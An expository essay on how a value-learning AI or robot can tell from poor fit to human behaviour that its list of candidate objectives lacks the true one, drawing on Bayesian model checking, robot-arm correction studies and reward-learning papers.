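Arbital's example is a coin that someone believes lands heads 90% of the time. In 100 flips she expects about 90 heads, and any specific sequence with 90 heads has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ · 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. If she instead gets a random-looking sequence with 50 heads and 50 tails, its probability is 0.9⁵⁰ · 0.1⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵³. Her surprise, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 120.4, when she expected 32.5 with a standard deviation of 6.6. She can conclude that something is wrong with her hypothesis before it occurs to her that the coin might be fair.

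| Hypothesis | Result of 100 flips | Expected surprise | Actual surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% heads | 50 heads and 50 tails, no pattern | 32.5 | 120.4 |
| 90% heads | All heads | 32.5 | 10.5 |
| Fair coin | 50 heads and 50 tails, no pattern | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Fair coin | TTHHTTHH and so on | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Fair coin | All heads | 69.3 | 69.3 |

The last three rows show that checking a model's fit can fail to reveal a missing hypothesis. A fair coin gives every sequence the same probability, so no sequence can be more surprising than expected. If someone believes the coin is fair and sees pairs of tails and heads alternate 25 times, she can reject that belief only by thinking of a hypothesis that predicts the pattern.

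A value learner has the same problem if it thinks the person may be acting at random. When β = 0 in the noisily rational model of human behavior, every action is equally probable, so no action is evidence against the model. An agent that can lower β can therefore attribute any poor fit to noise in the person's behavior. To notice that the true objective is missing, it has to treat a falling β as a warning.

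### Checking a model that has no rival

Bayes's rule compares hypotheses with each other, whereas this test checks the data against a single hypothesis's predictions. The commenter on Arbital's page calls the test "extra-Bayesian" because it depends on the probabilities of data that nobody observed. Bayesians usually avoid such probabilities, and Arbital gives a standard reason, which is that they can make the significance of the same data depend on what the experimenter planned. Someone flips a coin six times and gets five heads and then a tail. If she had planned to flip until the first tail, the probability that a fair coin would need six or more flips is 1/32, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If she had planned six flips, the probability of at most one tail is 7/64, which is not. Arbital's test at least avoids choosing which feature of the data to count, because it uses the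 probability of the exact sequence.

Other statisticians consider such checks an essential part of Bayesian practice. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe the posterior predictive check. The analyst fits a model to the data y, uses the fitted model to simulate many replicated datasets yʳᵉᵖ, and picks a summary T that is large when the model fits badly. She then calculates

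Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) > T(y) | y),

the share of simulated datasets that look worse than the real one. If it is tiny, the model fails in the respect that T measures. Gelman and Shalizi point out that this is an ordinary posterior probability within the model. Statisticians dispute which version of the check is best, but all sides agree that it lets them reject a Bayesian model without a specific alternative.

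Suppose the agent in the running example makes ten small trial changes, and the person undoes four of them. Both listed objectives give her a 2% chance of undoing any one trial. The expected surprise is about 1.0, and the actual surprise is about 15.8. In simulations from the agent's model, she would undo four or more trials about three times in 100,000. Yet the result doesn't change the agent's relative credences in objectives 1 and 2, because both give her behaviour the same low probability.

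Gelman and Shalizi explain that when the truth is outside the hypothesis class, belief tends to concentrate on the hypotheses that come closest to predicting the data. This is how the food inspector whose five tests all came up positive became almost certain of the careless-kitchen hypothesis. But under that hypothesis, the surprise of her results was 8.0, compared with an expected 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

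Gelman and Shalizi argue that adding "none of the above" to the list is not a small technical repair, because it would change the posterior substantially even if someone could calculate its likelihood. They prefer to use a model's failures to improve it. In their own work on American elections, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Plots of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true. Physicists were in a similar position around 1900, when they could tell that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

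This approach has gaps, and Gelman himself acknowledges that his philosophy is underdeveloped, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). It also assumes that every model is false. In *Comment*, Gelman (2008) accepts in advance that a model differs from the data and treats checking as a way to explore how. If an agent takes the catch-all to mean that no listed objective is exactly right, r should be close to 1 for almost any list, and enough data will always produce a significant misfit. Most of those errors will be harmless, so designers need to choose summaries T that respond to errors large enough to change which action is best.

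### A robot arm that discounts what it cannot explain

The main early experiments on fit as a sign of a missing objective involve the robot arm that mistook a push away from the person for a request to move closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues looked for a way to recognise such a push in real time. Their robot first measures how the push changed the features it tracks, such as the height of the cup. It then works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change. If u is the actual push, u\* the smallest one and k the number of dimensions in which the person can push, the estimate is

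β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Someone who wants the cup lower will push almost straight down, so little of her effort is wasted and β̂ is high. With k = 7, a push of squared size 10 gives β̂ = 7 if the smallest push with the same effect on the features the robot knows about has squared size 9.5, but only 0.5 if that smallest push has squared size 3. In the second case, most of her effort did not change those features, so she was probably trying to change something else.

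The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a known feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew. It then multiplies the usual update to its objective by a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with this probability. When the weight is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

Bobu and colleagues first recorded single pushes from 12 people on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup, and varied which features the robot's model included. The estimate was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct features missing from the model still noticeably changed the ones it included, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things nobody meant to teach it.

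In a second study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it learned. It either carried the cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle, and in each case its model either included the relevant feature or lacked it. When the feature was missing, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired motion than a method that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001), and the two did equally well when the feature was present. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. One would expect this from a method that only reduces learning, since it helps the robot avoid learning the wrong thing but does not add the missing feature to its model.

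*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. The robot now holds a joint belief about the objective and β. Doubling all the weights in an objective while halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

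Twelve people guided the robot arm from a shelf to a table while it held a cup. The robot's model covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations were each enough for the robot to infer the right objective with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model did not cover, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all objectives at the lowest values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations strengthened this result.

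### Poor fit when nothing is missing

Two other cases from the same study show how the signal can mislead. In one, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot's model included. The model added up the distance over the whole path, so the ideal motion was to drop to the table at once and stay there. Most people lowered the arm gradually because that felt more natural. The robot could not clearly identify the objective from a single demonstration, but it found the right one when given all 12.

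The robot can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the paper's simulations, the true objective was always among the robot's hypotheses, but mistakes about the person's options could still lead it to believe almost the opposite of the truth. Some kinds of mistake also tended to make it overconfident.

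Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot revert to a safe baseline policy if a person does something its model ruled out. That is sensible whatever the cause, but the person's action doesn't mean that an objective is missing. The robot might instead need a better model of what the person can see and do.

Erratic behavior also lowers the fit. The four undone trials could come from someone who wants exactly what objective 1 describes but sometimes presses the wrong button. The agent can test this by repeating all ten trials. If she presses undo at random 40% of the time, the chance that she undoes the same four and no others is about 1 in 840. If she has a stable wish that those four trials violate, she will probably undo them again. The agent can run this test without knowing what the wish is. But it can't use the test to distinguish a wish from a stable misunderstanding, such as a belief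 that those four changes delete her files.

### Good fit when the objective is missing

A good fit is reassuring only if an incomplete list of objectives would probably have produced a bad one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe when it would probably find an error that is present, and many sources of data about people do not provide a severe test. Suppose the agent has offered only the small change, and the person has always accepted it. Objectives 1 and 2 predict this well, but so does the earlier third objective, which gives the large change −60 and the small change 10. If the third objective is the true one, surprise will stay at normal levels until the agent makes the large change.

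The robot arm had this problem when people started from a different position. They were again trying to keep the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also kept it away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Its confidence dropped when it considered all 12 demonstrations together, because other people had taken a path that ignored the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this masking to get worse as models become more expressive, because a richer set of objectives can explain almost any single input. Detecting the missing objective then requires many varied inputs that no objective in the model can explain together.

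Sometimes the person hasn't shown the robot enough. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. Her paths pass the laptop at varying distances, so the robot concludes that this distance doesn't matter. The paper's method treats such variation as a reason to ask, because features that a demonstrator attends to tend to vary little. When a feature varies a lot, the robot tells her that it is uncertain about that feature and requests new demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, targeted questions recovered people's objectives better than random ones. However, the robot can ask only about features already on its list, so the method cannot reveal one that is missing.

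Reward models, which predict raters' choices in language model training, raise similar difficulties. If a reward model gives the answer it rates as more likely to be chosen a probability of 0.9 each time, its expected surprise is about 0.33 per comparison. If raters choose that answer only 70% of the time, the actual surprise is about 0.76, and over 1,000 comparisons that gap is far too large to be chance. But developers could retrain the model to give those answers a probability of 0.7. Expected and actual surprise would then both be about 0.61 and the warning would disappear, even if raters had chosen the other answers because they cared about something the model didn't represent.

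Another approach is to train several reward models and treat differences between their scores as a measure of uncertainty. This can show when it is unclear which model is right, but if all the models lack the same feature, they may give an answer similar wrong scores.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a perfect fit can lead to the worst possible result. It studies objectives that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. In the paper's main example, an agent can wait without penalty, then pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to briefly reach a valuable goal. It must then wait a long time before it can try again.

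Suppose the goal is worth 100, the intermediate state is worth −1, and a full cycle takes 1,000 steps. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. Now suppose it has learned the right value for everything except the intermediate state, which it scores at +5 instead of −1. Staying there seems worth 5 per step, while pursuing the goal still seems worth about 0.1. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever and loses 1 point per step, the lowest average available.

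Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning from comparisons can produce this outcome. In their model, people judge a step partly by where it is likely to lead, but the learning method treats their judgements as based only on the step's immediate reward. When people compare single steps and the data are unlimited, the method learns how promising each state is and treats that as the reward. The learned function then predicts the probability of every choice exactly, so checking its fit to those choices would not reveal the error, which appears only when an agent starts to optimise the function.

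### From surprise to action

Suppose a bad fit does come from a missing objective. In *planecrash*, Keltham advises people on what to do when all their hypotheses score worse than those hypotheses predicted. They should look harder for better hypotheses the worse things are going, spread their predictions more widely, and, if ignorance makes their problem harder, become more pessimistic about getting what they want.

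The second and third parts do little to help the agent in the running example. The large change always scores at least as high as the small one, however the agent divides its belief between objectives 1 and 2. Pessimism changes the choice only if it lowers the large change's score by more than the small one's, and the surprise gives the agent no basis for doing that.

The surprise can raise r. The exact pattern of four undone trials has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ under both listed objectives. The catch-all has no likelihood of its own, so suppose, for illustration, that she would be equally likely to keep or undo each trial under it. The pattern then has a probability of about 10⁻³, and r rises from 0.1 to 0.999. Even if the pattern were 100 times less probable under the catch-all, r would still rise to 0.88. A severe misfit makes the result less sensitive to a number that nobody can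 justify precisely, provided that the agent has ruled out erratic behaviour and mistakes about what she can do.

Opposite unlisted objectives can produce the same misfit. One person might undo the four trials because they moved files she wanted left alone. Another might undo them because a partly changed system is worse for her than either the old system or a complete overhaul.

| Reason for undoing the trials | A under this objective | B under this objective | Expected utility of A at r = 0.5 | Expected utility of B at r = 0.5 | Best action |
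| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She wants her files left where they are | −50 | −5 | −15 | 2.5 | B |
| She dislikes partial changes | 40 | −5 | 30 | 2.5 | A |

If both people behave identically in the trials, the agent calculates the same surprise and the same r for both, because the surprise depends only on what they did and what objectives 1 and 2 predicted. Her behaviour may contain clues about the missing objective, but to find them the agent has to look at which trials she undid, and the surprise score doesn't record that.

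Bobu and colleagues also describe different responses to the same low confidence. A robot that shares a task with someone could stop and ask what she wants. A robot that works on its own and gets an occasional push could ignore the push and carry on. A robot could also give more weight to the objectives in which it has more confidence. These responses can lead to opposite actions, and choosing among them depends on how bad it would be to interrupt the person or to be wrong. The same questions about deference and caution arise when r is high for any other reason.

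### Asking for the missing concept

Keltham's first suggestion, to search for better hypotheses, is the most useful for a value learner because the person whose values it is learning often has the missing concept. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2020), a robot asks for help when its known features cannot explain a person's correction. The person then moves the arm from positions where the missing feature is strong to positions where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the new feature from a few such movements and adds it to its objective. In experiments with a real arm and a simulated user study, this took less data and generalised better than learning a whole objective from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that people can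 teach a robot several features one at a time before combining them.

A correction can still be ambiguous, because dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and from anything next to the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) hold the robot's motion fixed and have the person rearrange the objects in a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Since only the objects move, the robot's posture and path cannot explain why the motion became acceptable. In one test, a cup that the robot did not need to avoid stood beside the laptop. No model learned from movements of the arm that the laptop was what mattered, but one of their models learned a feature close to the right one when the laptop moved instead. Ngui and colleagues generated the training examples themselves and have not yet studied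 how other people would use the method.

An agent may also need new words for causes and actions. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farmer whose barley comes up deformed despite his choosing what he thought were the best grain and fertiliser. A neighbour tells him that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. He had no concept of either and was unlikely to discover them by planting more barley. He now has to add fungus to the things he believes affect the harvest and to the things he cares about, and add applying fungicide to his possible actions.

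Their learning agent makes such additions whenever an expert mentions a new concept, and otherwise keeps its model as simple and as close to the old one as the evidence allows. In simulations it found the best policy even when it started unaware of factors the policy depended on. The expert in these simulations knows the whole problem and gives only sincere, competent and relevant advice. Innes and colleagues also assume the agent cannot recover past values of a variable it has just learned about. The farmer's old records do not show which crops had fungus, so he has to collect that evidence from scratch.

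The person in the running example may be a poorer expert on her own wishes, but she can help without explaining all of them. Suppose r is 0.5 and the agent asks about the four trials it had to undo. She says that she finds her files by where they are on the screen, so the agent adds the third objective, which scores the large change at −60 and the small one at 10. If 0.4 of credence moves from the residual to this objective, r falls to 0.1 and objectives 1 and 2 keep 0.25 each. The listed objectives now contribute −14 to the large change's score and 9 to the small one's. The remaining catch-all would have to favour the large change by more than 230 points to reverse this ranking.
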